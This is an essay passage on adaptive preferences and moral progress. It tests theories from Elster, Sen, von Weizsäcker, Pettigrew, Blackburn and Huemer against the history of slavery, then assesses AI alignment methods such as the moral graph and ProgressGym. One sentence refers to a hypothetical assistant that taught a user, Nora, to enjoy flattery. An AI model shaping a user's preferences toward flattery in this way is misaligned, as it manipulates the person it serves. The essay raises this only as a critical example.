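In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, asks why satisfying wants should be the test of justice when the available options may have shaped those wants. A utilitarian who counts satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason to keep them from him. Elster calls preferences like the fox's adaptive, meaning they have adjusted to what a person can get.

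LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster uses "adaptive preferences" to mean an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. A runner with a ruined knee who takes up swimming and learns to love it doesn't fit this definition, because the change is deliberate. Elster also warns that if preferences adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so we couldn't use them to decide what to do.

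Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum use the idea more broadly, for people whose expectations have adjusted to poverty or low status. Sen argues that people deprived for a long time often learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure of their satisfaction hides how little they have. He cites a 1944 health survey in India, after the Bengal famine. Many widowers but hardly any widows said their health was poor, although widows were especially deprived.

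Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, describes malnourished women in an Indian village without a reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this, and didn't consider their conditions unhealthy, until a government programme encouraged them to question how they lived. They then protested to the local government and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (Nussbaum 2001), she concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She would rely instead on a list of central capabilities, which includes many things that people have long preferred not to let women do.

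A preference theorist can interpret the village differently. The women may have preferred clean water all along, meaning they would have chosen it if anyone had offered it. The programme would then have told them what was possible and given them a reason to ask, without changing what they wanted. Someone who puts up with the least bad option available hasn't necessarily come to like it. The Camaicans in Hare's story, who chose slavery over destitution, might still have wanted both freedom and food.

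### How slaveholders produced contentment

Frederick Douglass, in *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, an American Slave* (1845), gives several reasons to distrust reports that enslaved people were content. He tells of a man on a Maryland plantation who met his owner, Colonel Lloyd, on the road and didn't recognize him, because Lloyd had so many slaves that they didn't all know him by sight. Lloyd asked who owned him and whether he was treated well. The man named Lloyd and said he was not treated well. A few weeks later, he was put in chains and sent to Georgia. Douglass says that because of such cases, enslaved people who were asked nearly always said they were content and had kind masters.

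That is a problem for surveys, but not for preference theories, since the man's true preference was the one he stated before he learned how dangerous it was to state it. The harder cases are when slaveholders tried to change what people wanted. When Douglass was a child, his mistress in Baltimore began teaching him to read. She stopped on her husband's advice and then tried to keep anyone else from teaching him, which Douglass describes as shutting him up in "mental darkness". He also believed that slaveholders encouraged heavy drinking over the Christmas holidays to make people sick of freedom. After a few days of drinking, he says, many felt that being slaves to rum was about as bad as being slaves to a man.

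Douglass concluded that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one". The slave must see no inconsistency in slavery and come to feel that it is right. Whenever Douglass's own treatment improved, he wanted freedom more and started planning to get it, which is the opposite of what a theory of adaptation might predict.

Douglass was an exceptional man writing to persuade people to oppose slavery. But if he is right about how slaves were made content, a preference theorist has good reason to discount their contentment. She can ask what a contented slave would prefer if he could read, knew how free people lived and had spent a sober week among them. This is an idealised preference of the kind Harsanyi and Railton rely on, and it requires little more than undoing what the slaveholder did.

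Other philosophers warn against discounting adaptive preferences in general, because nearly everybody has them and most are harmless. A girl who grows too tall for ballet may come to prefer teaching, and nobody would say that her pleasure in it doesn't count. According to one defence of such preferences, whether they count depends on whether the person would stand by them after reflecting on them and on how she came to have them. The teacher probably would, but the fox probably wouldn't if he noticed that he started to think the grapes were sour just when he gave up jumping for them.

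This test also seems to give the right answer for the slave Douglass describes, whose contentment depends on his not reflecting. But it needs an account of what counts as reflection. If any amount is enough, a man who has only ever heard his master's arguments might think them over and agree. If reflection requires full information, the teacher may fail too, because, as Sobel argued, nobody can know what it is like to live every alternative life.

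### Two regimes, each with its supporters

Actual slavery didn't win over most enslaved people, as their flight to the Union army showed. Yet a theory of progress should be able to say what would have been wrong if it had. Consider an imaginary country of 100 people that could have either slavery or freedom. After a generation under slavery, 90 of them, including most of those enslaved, prefer it to freedom. After a generation of freedom, 90 prefer freedom. Nobody lies about this, and everyone cares equally strongly. Writing ≻ with a subscript for the regime that formed the preference, most people have

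slavery ≻ₛ freedom under slavery, and freedom ≻_f slavery under freedom.

A visitor who counted everyone equally would find 90% support for whichever regime was in place. Equal counting was enough to show that American emancipation satisfied people's preferences better than slavery had, but it can't rank the two regimes here.

The visitor might instead watch one regime replace the other and judge the change. A useful check on any rule for judging such changes is to apply it to the same history in reverse. If the move from slavery to freedom is progress under the rule, the reverse move should be a decline.

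| Rule | Slavery, then freedom | Freedom, then slavery |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the later preferences | Progress | Progress |
| Trust the earlier preferences | Decline | Decline |
| Give a verdict only if both agree | None | None |

Trusting the later preferences agrees with our view of abolition, but only because the preferences that favor abolition came later. By the same rule, the assistant that taught Nora to enjoy flattery did well, because her later preferences favor flattery.

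The check can't show that a rule is good, since "slavery is always progress" also passes, but failing it is a serious problem for any rule meant to measure improvement.

The preference theorist can object that the imaginary country is too symmetrical to be realistic. John Stuart Mill suggested that the best judges of two pleasures are the people who have experienced both. This rule fails the check in the imaginary country because people there always end up preferring their latest regime. Real people were much less likely to come to prefer slavery. Kidnappers sold Solomon Northup, a free man from New York, into slavery in 1841, and he still wanted to go home 12 years later. Few freed people wanted to return to slavery. If people who have known both conditions prefer freedom regardless of which came first, their preferences do favour one regime over the other. This is probably the best evidence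 about slavery that we can get from preferences. Such evidence would be much weaker for practices that people rarely leave after growing up with them, such as some restrictions on women.

### Improvements that can't run in a circle

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker has tried to identify what counts as improvement even when people grow to like what they have. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he compares judging people's circumstances by preferences that those circumstances shape to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He suggests that the rod may still be useful if we know how its length changes.

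He uses "adaptive" in a more exact sense than Elster. Preferences are adaptive if

whenever y ≻ₓ x, it is also true that y ≻ᵧ x.

Under the condition in von Weizsäcker's *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), someone who is used to x but would rather have y will still prefer y to x once she is used to y. He uses himself as an example. If he would rather live in Paris while he is living in Berlin, he will still prefer Paris after he moves there. Fixed preferences satisfy the condition as a special case. He contrasts this with people who like change for its own sake and find whatever they have just left more attractive. A salesman could lead such a person through a series of "improvements" that ended where she began.

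An improving sequence is a series of steps in which each new situation is better than the last by the preferences the person has when he takes the step. For example, a man in harsh slavery might be so worn down that he would fear freedom but welcome milder treatment. The numbers are the scores he would give all the conditions after getting used to each one.

| Used to | Harsh slavery | Milder slavery | Freedom |
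|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh slavery | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Milder slavery | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Freedom | 5 | 25 | 80 |

At first the slave would refuse freedom, because he scores it at 10 and his present harsh slavery at 20. But he would accept milder slavery, which he scores at 30. Once he is used to that, he scores it at 35 and freedom at 50, so he now wants to be free. Douglass reported roughly this about himself. After getting used to freedom, the former slave scores it at 80 and wouldn't accept either form of slavery. An improving sequence therefore leads from harsh slavery to freedom, and none leads back.

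In this table each condition gets its highest score from someone who is used to it. Von Weizsäcker shows that improving sequences can never run in a circle when this is so. If q₀ stands for the preferences formed by situation x₀, q₁ for those formed by x₁, and so on, then

U(x₀; q₀) < U(x₁; q₀) ≤ U(x₁; q₁) < U(x₂; q₁) ≤ U(x₂; q₂).

The strict inequalities hold because he accepts a step only if it improves his situation by his current preferences. The others hold because getting used to a situation can't lower its score. For the man in the table, the series is 20, 30, 35, 50 and 80. Since the series never falls, it can't return to 20 once it has risen.

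The short proof assumes that scores mean the same thing before and after his preferences change. Von Weizsäcker's main theorem does without this assumption and uses only rankings, but it needs further conditions. He shows why with three options:

- someone used to A ranks them B, A, C;
- someone used to B ranks them C, B, A;
- someone used to C ranks them A, C, B.

These preferences are adaptive by his definition, yet this person would willingly move from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. To rule out such circles, he assumes that options are baskets of goods, that preferences change smoothly and that people want more of everything. He also limits how often the indifference curves of two different sets of preferences can cross. For three or more goods, he further assumes that people can always replace a roundabout step with a more direct one. These assumptions are reasonable for bread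 and wine, but it is less clear that they fit a choice between legal systems, which may have nothing halfway between them.

When the result applies, it passes the reversed-history check. If a society could move from slavery to freedom by steps that people welcomed at the time, it couldn't return to slavery by steps of that kind. This is an achievement because the theorist has found a direction of improvement without saying which preferences are right.

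But the mathematics doesn't require that direction to lead to freedom. Replace "harsh slavery" in the table with "poor but free", "milder slavery" with "debt bondage" and "freedom" with "slavery". The same numbers now describe a hungry farmer who accepts a loan tied to years of work, gets used to depending on the lender and finally welcomes permanent bondage. The theory would rank slavery highest. In the two-regime country, it can't rank the two regimes at all, because neither side would ever choose to leave its own regime.

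Critics have also questioned whether a situation is better just because it can be reached by a series of improvements. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people would choose such a series over staying where they are, as long as they don't expect to end up back where they started. The economist Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, replies that this is plausible for someone learning the piano but much less so for someone acquiring a taste for tobacco or alcohol. Yet a smoker's preferences may be adaptive in the sense von Weizsäcker's argument requires.

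Vanberg also worries that the theory could justify coercion. If the end of a sequence is truly better, a policymaker might force people to jump straight to it, as a parent might force a child to practise. A planter could likewise object that freeing a contented slave is coercion. However, emancipation doesn't require the freed man to leave. If he likes his work and his employer, he can stay, and the only change is that his employer can no longer stop him from changing his mind. Enslaving a free man takes away his choice, and a ranking of the two regimes leaves out this difference between freeing and enslaving.

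Von Weizsäcker sees a use for changes that people at first oppose. In a market, he says, an entrepreneur can introduce a product that most people would have voted against, and they may later agree that it was an improvement. He mentions that the kings of Prussia had trouble getting their subjects to eat potatoes, which they later came to prefer. Similarly, some people who opposed abolition later accepted it. But in the two-regime country, a ruler who imposed slavery could point to the same later approval. If later approval alone made a change an improvement, the rule would fail the reversed-history check again.

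Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, argues that adaptive preferences are a prerequisite for stable and legitimate institutions. Slavery shows why stability is weak evidence of legitimacy. It lasted for more than two centuries in North America, in large part because of patrols, whips and laws against teaching enslaved people to read.

### Giving past and future selves a say

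The philosopher Richard Pettigrew takes another approach in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He considers decisions that will change what a person values, such as whether to become a parent. He treats the person's past, present and future selves rather like a group making a joint decision, and takes a weighted average of how each self scores an outcome. Her future selves depend on what she chooses, so each option is judged partly by the person she would become if she took it.

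This might work as follows for one person in the two-regime country. Suppose he scores slavery at 60 and freedom at 40 when he is used to slavery, and slavery at 10 and freedom at 90 when he is used to freedom. His past and present selves together get half the weight, and his future selves get the other half.

| Starting point | If he is free from now on | If he is enslaved from now on |
|---|---|---|
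| Used to slavery | ½ × 40 + ½ × 90 = 65 | 60 |
| Used to freedom | 90 | ½ × 10 + ½ × 60 = 35 |

With these numbers, freedom wins from both starting points, so the proposal passes the reversed-history check. It passes because free people in this example value freedom more than contented slaves value slavery. That seems likely to be true of real people too, and a simple count of supporters leaves out this difference.

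The result depends on the weights, though. If the man's future selves had less than 40% of the weight, staying in slavery would come out ahead for him. Pettigrew doesn't think one set of weights is right for everybody, and he allows people to give more weight to the selves they feel closest to. If people scored the regime they were used to at, say, 60 and the other at 40, his method would favour whichever regime was already in place, by 60 to 50.

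A cruel government could also exploit the proposal by conditioning people more thoroughly. If the man scored slavery at 100 and freedom at 0, continuing as a slave would score 100 and emancipation 45. The case for keeping people enslaved therefore gets stronger as the slaveholder gets better at making them content. Pettigrew could answer that some selves deserve less weight because others manipulated them, but he would again have to say which influences count as manipulation.

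Pettigrew's method applies to one person's life and would be hard to extend to a whole country. He argues that we can owe something to our past selves when we benefit from their sacrifices. British voters in 1833 owed no similar debt to the investors who had profited from the slave trade in 1733. It would be absurd to give those investors a share of the vote on abolition just because they belonged to an earlier stage of "Britain".

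### Judging the past by present values

Someone could give up looking for a neutral rule and use her own values. She thinks slavery is wrong, so she calls abolition progress and would call slavery's return a decline, whatever people thought about it afterwards. This approach passes the reversed-history check without any calculation.

The obvious objection is that judging history by our present values looks like self-congratulation. Any society that does this will see history as progress toward itself. People in the two-regime country who had slid back into slavery would judge by their present values too, and would consider freedom a mistake.

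The philosopher Simon Blackburn tries to show why such judgements can be more than this, with a theory he calls quasi-realism. He starts from the view that moral statements express attitudes instead of describing moral facts. Someone who says "slavery is wrong" is mainly voicing her opposition to it. He then argues that people who hold this view are still entitled to talk about truth, error and improvement in ethics.

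For Blackburn, the claim that slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it expresses another attitude, though it sounds like a claim about facts that don't depend on us. The attitude is opposition to slavery in all circumstances, including imaginary ones in which we have learned to like it. If someone asks a person with this attitude why slavery is wrong, she will talk about whips and broken families, not her own disapproval.

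Blackburn can also explain moral error. People have attitudes about how to form attitudes. We think better of a view if the person who holds it is well informed, imaginative and willing to listen to those it affects. By these standards, John Newton's views improved when he began to see the slave trade with horror. The same standards can count against us, so accepting this account of progress isn't simply a way to flatter ourselves. If we have avoided finding out how farms treat animals, we have reason to suspect that our view of meat is worse than the one we would reach by looking.

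Andy Egan objected in *Quasi-Realism and Fundamental Moral Error* (2007) that some smugness remains. Suppose Blackburn understands a moral mistake as a view that a person would abandon after changes she would regard as improvements. Some of her views may be so basic that no such change would shift them. She can say that other people's basic views are mistaken, but it seems her own can't be. A committed slaveholder with equally stable views could claim the same immunity from error.

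Blackburn replied that he had never offered this as a definition of a mistake. Calling a view mistaken is just rejecting it, and nobody has to accept that her most stubborn views are guaranteed to be true. That would itself be a moral opinion, and a very conceited one. The reply seems sound but limited. It lets an opponent of slavery say that the contented slaveholder is wrong while admitting that she could be wrong herself. It doesn't give her an argument that would persuade him, and Blackburn doesn't think any theory could supply one from outside all moral attitudes.

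Blackburn's view matters to the dispute about preferences because the attitudes in his theory are fairly similar to preferences. If he is right, people can speak of moral progress even if valuing something is fundamentally being for or against it. But they do so by using their attitudes to judge slavery. A preference theorist instead records everyone's attitudes, perhaps including her own, and tries to derive a verdict from them, which the two-regime country shows may not be possible.

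### Convergence as evidence

Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, want more than this. Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016) that the history of moral opinion is evidence for realism. Over the past few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, restricted torture, given women the vote and rejected wars of conquest. These societies started from very different traditions, but all moved towards treating people as equals and using less violence.

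Huemer thinks that a theory on which values are only products of culture or evolution could explain why values change, but has trouble explaining why so many of them change in the same direction. His explanation is that some people in each generation see past the prejudices of their time and recognise a moral truth. They persuade others, and the next generation starts from a slightly better position. If he is right, abolition differs from giving up hats because, as with the germ theory of disease, people came to accept something that was true all along.

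A critic can point to other reasons for societies to become alike. Powerful countries spread their customs through trade, conquest and example. Men in Tokyo, Lagos and São Paulo now wear much the same business suits, but this doesn't show that suits are better than the clothes they replaced. Britain used its navy to suppress other countries' slave trading, so some of the agreement about slavery was first imposed by force. Growing wealth may also have made people less willing to tolerate violence, whether or not tolerating it was a mistake.

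There was also once wide agreement that slavery was acceptable. It existed for thousands of years in societies with very different religions and governments, and few philosophers in any of them called for its abolition. The reversed-history check therefore applies to the realist too. If agreement alone were evidence of moral truth, an observer in the year 1000 would have had good evidence that slavery was acceptable.

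Huemer can reply that his evidence is change in opinion, particularly change that ignorance and self-interest don't explain. Self-interest easily explains the ancient consensus, since the people who wrote the laws and the philosophy often owned slaves. Abolitionists gained little by comparison, and many people in Manchester petitioned against a trade that made their city rich. It also helps his case that opinion changed as people lost the power to ignore those whom slavery harmed, a power that Anderson identifies as a source of error.

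This is a good reason to give the two agreements different weight, but it weakens the appeal to convergence. The argument now depends mostly on claims about who profited, whom people had heard from and what they knew, and a person could accept those claims without being a realist. Blackburn, for example, could say that he admires better-informed and less self-interested opinions. Huemer's argument needs the further claim that moral truth explains the trend better than the gradual removal of ignorance and bias among people who already cared somewhat about one another. The history of abolition seems to fit both explanations about equally well.

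## The moral graph and other attempts to record reasons

A ranking can show that Parliament turned against the slave trade, but historians have to infer why from sermons, petitions and sugar prices. Edelman and colleagues propose recording people's reasons from the start, using thick models of value, which represent the structure of people's values and the reasons for them as well as a ranking. Their most detailed example is the moral graph, which three of them had already tried out with 500 Americans. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports the results.

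### How the moral graph works

The sample matched the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion. In another, a parent wants a ten-year-old to do his homework. The third asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The procedure then went like this:

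1. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asks the participant how ChatGPT should answer. If she replies with a slogan or a rule, it asks about a choice she has made herself, or about someone she admires, and what that person paid attention to.
2. The chatbot leaves out anything that matters only as a means. Someone choosing a restaurant for an evening with an old friend checks that it is open and that the two of them can talk intimately there, but only intimacy is something she values. The remaining considerations go on a "values card" with a title.
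3. GPT-4 writes stories in which somebody moves from one card to another. The participant reads three of them and says whether the person became wiser.
4. If most participants say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the second. Each arrow applies to a particular context, such as motivating a child.

The researchers call a new value "wiser" than an old one if someone who learns to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one in that context. The new value either clarifies what the old one was about or balances it against something else that matters. In one story, a person who relies on discipline feels exhausted, then spends hours reading about astronomy out of curiosity and decides that curiosity is the better route to achievement. Participants agreed that this was a gain in wisdom. They didn't think the same of a move from encouraging curiosity to building a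 healthy family, which seemed more like a switch to a different concern.

The researchers rank the cards with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them. Suppose one arrow runs from card B to card A and another from A to D. A simple count of incoming arrows would tie A and D at one each. In the usual version of PageRank, each card here scores 0.15 plus 85% of the score of any card pointing to it, which gives B 0.15, A 0.28 and D 0.39. D scores higher than A because the card it beat had itself beaten another.

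The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% finished with a card. The final graph had 85 different values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own card's final place was fair. The researchers also tried Pol.is, a website where people vote on each other's statements, with separate samples of 300. It scored lower on such questions.

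These are good results for questions as divisive as abortion, but the agreement may be weaker than it looks. Klingefjord and colleagues say in an appendix that 89% of people whose card lost endorsed the winning card ahead of their own. The survey question they cite asked only whether the person's card was in a fair place, and people can think an election fair without agreeing with the winner. The researchers also instructed GPT-4 to make each move seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by reversing the astronomy story, so that a person flits from one interest to the next until she discovers discipline. If participants called her wiser too, the arrow would depend more on the storytelling than on the values.

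The interviews can also lose people's reasons. One participant began by saying that abortion is murder. The chatbot eventually offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she couldn't encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow a false religion. The chatbot told her the card would guide only her own conversations, although the study was collecting values to shape how ChatGPT answers everyone. She accepted the card, but "only with fellow Christians". The card doesn't mention her belief that abortion kills someone, which was presumably her main reason. Edelman and colleagues warn that when people state their values in long conversations with an AI, it is hard to tell what they would have said unprompted from what they merely accepted. The warning seems to apply to this method too.

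At the time, the researchers hadn't trained a model on a moral graph, though they were working on doing so with a larger one. In 2025 Edelman and colleagues still described thick models as mostly theoretical and listed as an open question whether the method could work for larger and more diverse populations.

### Interviewing Ruth and Dan

The interview would probably work well for the two phone users. If the chatbot asked what they pay attention to on the app, Ruth might mention news she can reply to and signs that a friend is having a hard time, while Dan might say only that he wants to see the next post. If the chatbot then asked Dan about an evening he was glad of, he could describe getting absorbed in a novel and thinking about it the next day. The researcher would then know what he values about reading, which an analyst wouldn't learn by merely discarding his evening choices.

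But the moral graph is better at describing connection than at detecting compulsion, because the card records what Dan says he attends to, which may not be what keeps him on the app. He might truthfully say that he opens it to see how his friends are, produce a card much like Ruth's, and still stay for an hour after reading their news. To find out what keeps him there, the company would need evidence about his behaviour or his regret, much of which preference theorists already know how to collect.

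The arrows bring in other people's judgments, which could help the man whose family taught him to be ashamed of his relationship. His own card might be about loyalty to his parents. Other participants might think that someone who moved from that card to one about honesty with the people he loves had become wiser, and he might agree when he read the story. If all the participants came from his home town, though, the arrow might point the other way.

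### A moral graph of 1780

Suppose a researcher had interviewed slave owners in Jamaica in 1780. One planter says he watches for signs that his workers have stopped fearing him. Another says he makes sure his own workers are fed, and nursed when they are ill. The owners then vote on a story in which the harsh planter discovers that kindness brings him the order he had wanted. Most might well call him wiser, and the researcher would draw an arrow from harsh mastery to kind mastery. That change would be some improvement for the workers, but a story in which a planter realises that he has no right to own anyone would probably lose the vote.

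The interview might not work much better for an abolitionist. Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social order over another, and their chatbot asks questions meant to uncover the personal value behind such statements. "Slavery should be abolished" is ideological by that definition. The abolitionist might end up with a card about compassion for people who are suffering, which the kind planter could also receive.

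If enslaved people were interviewed as well, the other participants could still outvote them on every comparison, because an arrow needs a majority. A representative sample of 500 people in the United States in 1860 would have included about 65 enslaved people. The graph also doesn't record how strongly people feel or how much they stand to lose. Adding up preferences by strength does better on this point, as the estimates for American emancipation showed.

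In the method's defence, it may be able to identify people who know a subject from experience. In 60 of the interviews, the participant said she had had an abortion or considered one. The value these women most often expressed, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank scores as more people's judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The values of 65 enslaved people might likewise rise if others read their stories and recognised that they knew more about slavery. However, Anderson argued that powerful people seldom listen in this way until somebody makes it hard not to. The enslaved participants would also have good reason not to tell a stranger what they thought.

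Klingefjord and colleagues say that their method isn't suited to questions that are basically about who gains or loses power. They expect such conflicts to appear as cycles in the graph, and suggest either building separate models for each side or taking a vote. Slavery is a conflict of this kind, and neither suggestion would have helped enslaved people much.

Even so, a second round of interviews in 1830 could have recorded why people changed their minds, which a ranking does not. Someone like John Newton could have explained that he used to attend to his prayers and his crew but had overlooked the people in the hold. People who gave up hats would have no comparable mistake to describe. The graph could therefore distinguish changes people regard as learning from those they regard as fashion. But the Protestants who began to defend slavery in more idealistic terms may also have felt that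 they understood their faith better. If most participants had agreed with them, the arrow would have pointed towards slavery, so the graph can fail the reversed-history check.

Other thick models would have similar problems in 1780. Edelman and colleagues describe AI agents that learn a community's norms by looking for shared behaviour that individual desires don't explain. In Jamaica, such an agent would learn the norms of a slave society. They also describe agents that work out which rules people would agree to if they bargained, and what would happen if everybody acted the same way. These agents might reject slavery, but only if their designer included Isaac in the imagined bargain and didn't let the planter begin as his owner.

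### Is "wiser than" another preference?

Defenders of preferences can easily reply that "wiser than" is itself a ranking. An arrow from A to B means most respondents put B above A. PageRank is also neutral in the social choice theorists' sense. If a graph made by planters had the same pattern of arrows as one made by abolitionists, the top cards in both would get the same score, whatever was written on them.

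Klingefjord and colleagues could answer that respondents are judging something other than what they like. A strict father may prefer discipline and still admit that someone who moved on to curiosity had learned something. People can also use the definition of "wiser" to argue about a judgment, by reading two cards and asking whether the new value really takes care of what was important in the old one. If we know only that someone prefers B, we have nothing comparable to check.

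I think this answer is mostly right about the cards and weaker about the arrows. The cards contain considerations people gave in interviews, so they are more than a ranking. But an arrow rests on answers of "yes", "no" or "not sure", and the reasons in the story came from GPT-4. The researchers didn't ask respondents why they thought the person in the story had become wiser. We would mainly want the reasons behind the arrows to judge whether abolition was progress.

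Edelman and colleagues might add that they never meant the structure to settle which values are right. They compare it to a grammar, which determines what counts as a sentence but not what anyone should say. That is a reasonable aim, though a grammar allows false sentences as well as true ones. People can use the moral graph to record their reasons for rejecting slavery, but somebody still has to judge whether those reasons are good.

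### Reasons inside preference theory

Some theorists have tried to add reasons without giving up preferences. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, suggest that a person's preferences depend on which properties of the options matter to her. Her preferences can then change when she starts or stops caring about a property. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), they add a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. If M is the set of properties that matter to her, the model says roughly that

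x ≽ y exactly when the properties in M that x has rank at least as high as the properties in M that y has.

Suppose a British voter compares continuing the slave trade with abolishing it. Continuing has two properties, cheap sugar and the use of force against people, and abolition has neither. His weighing relation is

{cheap sugar} > {neither} > {cheap sugar, force}

and it stays the same throughout.

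| What matters to him | How he sees continuing | How he sees abolition | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap sugar | {cheap sugar} | {neither} | continue ≻ abolish |
| Cheap sugar and force | {cheap sugar, force} | {neither} | abolish ≻ continue |

This is a better record than the reversal alone, because it traces the change to the fact that he began to care about force. Like Stigler and Becker, the theorist can keep something stable beneath the changing preferences, but she doesn't have to explain the change by prices or incomes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that decision analysts already had a similar tool, multi-attribute utility theory, which treats each option as a list of properties. So preference theory does have some room for reasons of this sort.

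The model can also describe Dan. At breakfast he cares about his novel and his sleep, and with the feed open he cares about what the next post might be. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, allow what matters to a person to vary with the context in this way. They also allow for people who care about the context itself, as the dinner guest does when he declines the last slice of cake.

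But the same table could describe a man who stops wearing hats when he begins to care about fashion, with "warm head" in place of "cheap sugar" and "old-fashioned" in place of "force". Someone has to add that force against people is a better reason for giving something up than its being out of date. The theorist also can't say that people improve whenever they take more properties into account, because an employer who begins to consider applicants' race has got worse.

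Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2023), in *Revealed deliberate preference change*, study preference changes that people choose to make. They require that a person be able to justify a change by making some attribute of the options relevant or irrelevant to her choices, and that her successive changes come from consistent deliberation about which attributes to make relevant. They prove that a person meets both conditions exactly when she behaves as if she were maximising a meta-preference, in effect a preference about which attributes should count. In an earlier working paper, they give the example of an employer who stops discriminating. She has to make race irrelevant to all her future choices, so she can't ignore it when hiring clerks and bring it back when hiring managers.

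This gives an observer something to test. Suppose a member of Parliament votes against the slave trade in 1807 and says that he now takes the use of force against people into account. In 1833 he has to choose between full freedom and forced apprenticeship. If apprenticeship's only advantage is cheap sugar, and he votes for it, he hasn't made force relevant to his choices. He might reply that the Act couldn't pass without apprenticeship. The observer then has to add whether the Act can pass as another attribute and look at more of his votes.

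The theory can therefore help distinguish a change of principle from a whim or a pretence, using only a person's choices and a list of attributes. This is more than the critics' argument suggests. But a planter who decided that force should never again count in his choices, and stuck to it, would also pass the test, because his meta-preference would be as consistent as the abolitionist's.

### Learning moral change from old texts

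In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) look for a direction of moral change in historical texts. They worry that AI systems trained on present preferences will entrench present moral mistakes, and want systems that learn how values develop. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, nearly all of it in English, including books, newspapers, laws and speeches. They trained a smaller and a larger language model on each century's text, 18 models in all, to stand in for people of the time.

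The researchers ask each model questions about moral dilemmas and its view of the world, and turn the answers into 19 numbers. They can then measure how closely any two models agree, with 1 as a perfect match. They set three tasks:

- In PG-Follow, an AI has to keep up with the values of each century as it arrives.
- In PG-Predict, it also has to come close to the values of later centuries it hasn't seen.
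- In PG-Coevolve, the simulated people learn from the AI as well as the other way round, and the score depends on how close the people come to the values of later centuries.

One group of methods trains the AI on the current century's preferences. Another group projects past changes in preferences into the future. If one century's model scores an answer +1 (preferred) and the next century's model scores it −1 (rejected), a straight-line forecast for the third century is −3, a stronger rejection. The table shows the best score from each group.

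| Task | Full marks | Copying the current century | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Follow | 8 | 7.03 | 6.95 |
| PG-Predict | 45 | 31.68 | 31.33 |
| PG-Coevolve | 45 | 38.65 | 38.96 |

Forecasting made almost no difference, and on the prediction task the best method didn't forecast at all. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. They ran these tests only on the smaller models and acknowledge that the models reflect historical changes in values only to a limited extent. On some basic moral questions, the models from all nine centuries gave similar answers, so an AI could score fairly well without learning much about how values change.

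The scoring matters more for the slavery example. For each century, the researchers take the AI's highest match with that century or any later one, then add up the results. An AI that matches three successive centuries by 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 scores 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7, while one that matches them by 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 scores 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 2.1. If slavery had been abolished in the first century and restored by the last, an AI that approved of slavery would get the higher score.

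Qiu and colleagues' approach assumes that later values are better, although they describe it as neutral about values and as making no assumption about the direction of progress. It is neutral about the content of those values, but nothing else in the score distinguishes progress from a trend. One of their questions is how to interpret a discovery about the origin of the universe, and one of the possible answers is God's purposeful creation. If that answer becomes less common in later centuries, the score counts the change as progress, just as it does the rejection of slavery, and many religious people would disagree. The texts also come from people who could write and whose work was preserved, which leaves out most of those whom slaveholders kept from learning to read.

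Someone who already believes that these centuries brought moral progress on the whole could still use the data to study how it happened. Another difficulty, Qiu and colleagues point out, is that a forecast can extend an existing trend but can't easily produce a new moral idea, and new ideas seem to have driven much of past progress. They suggest that AI systems might also help by reasoning about moral philosophy, which would give people arguments to assess as well as forecasts.
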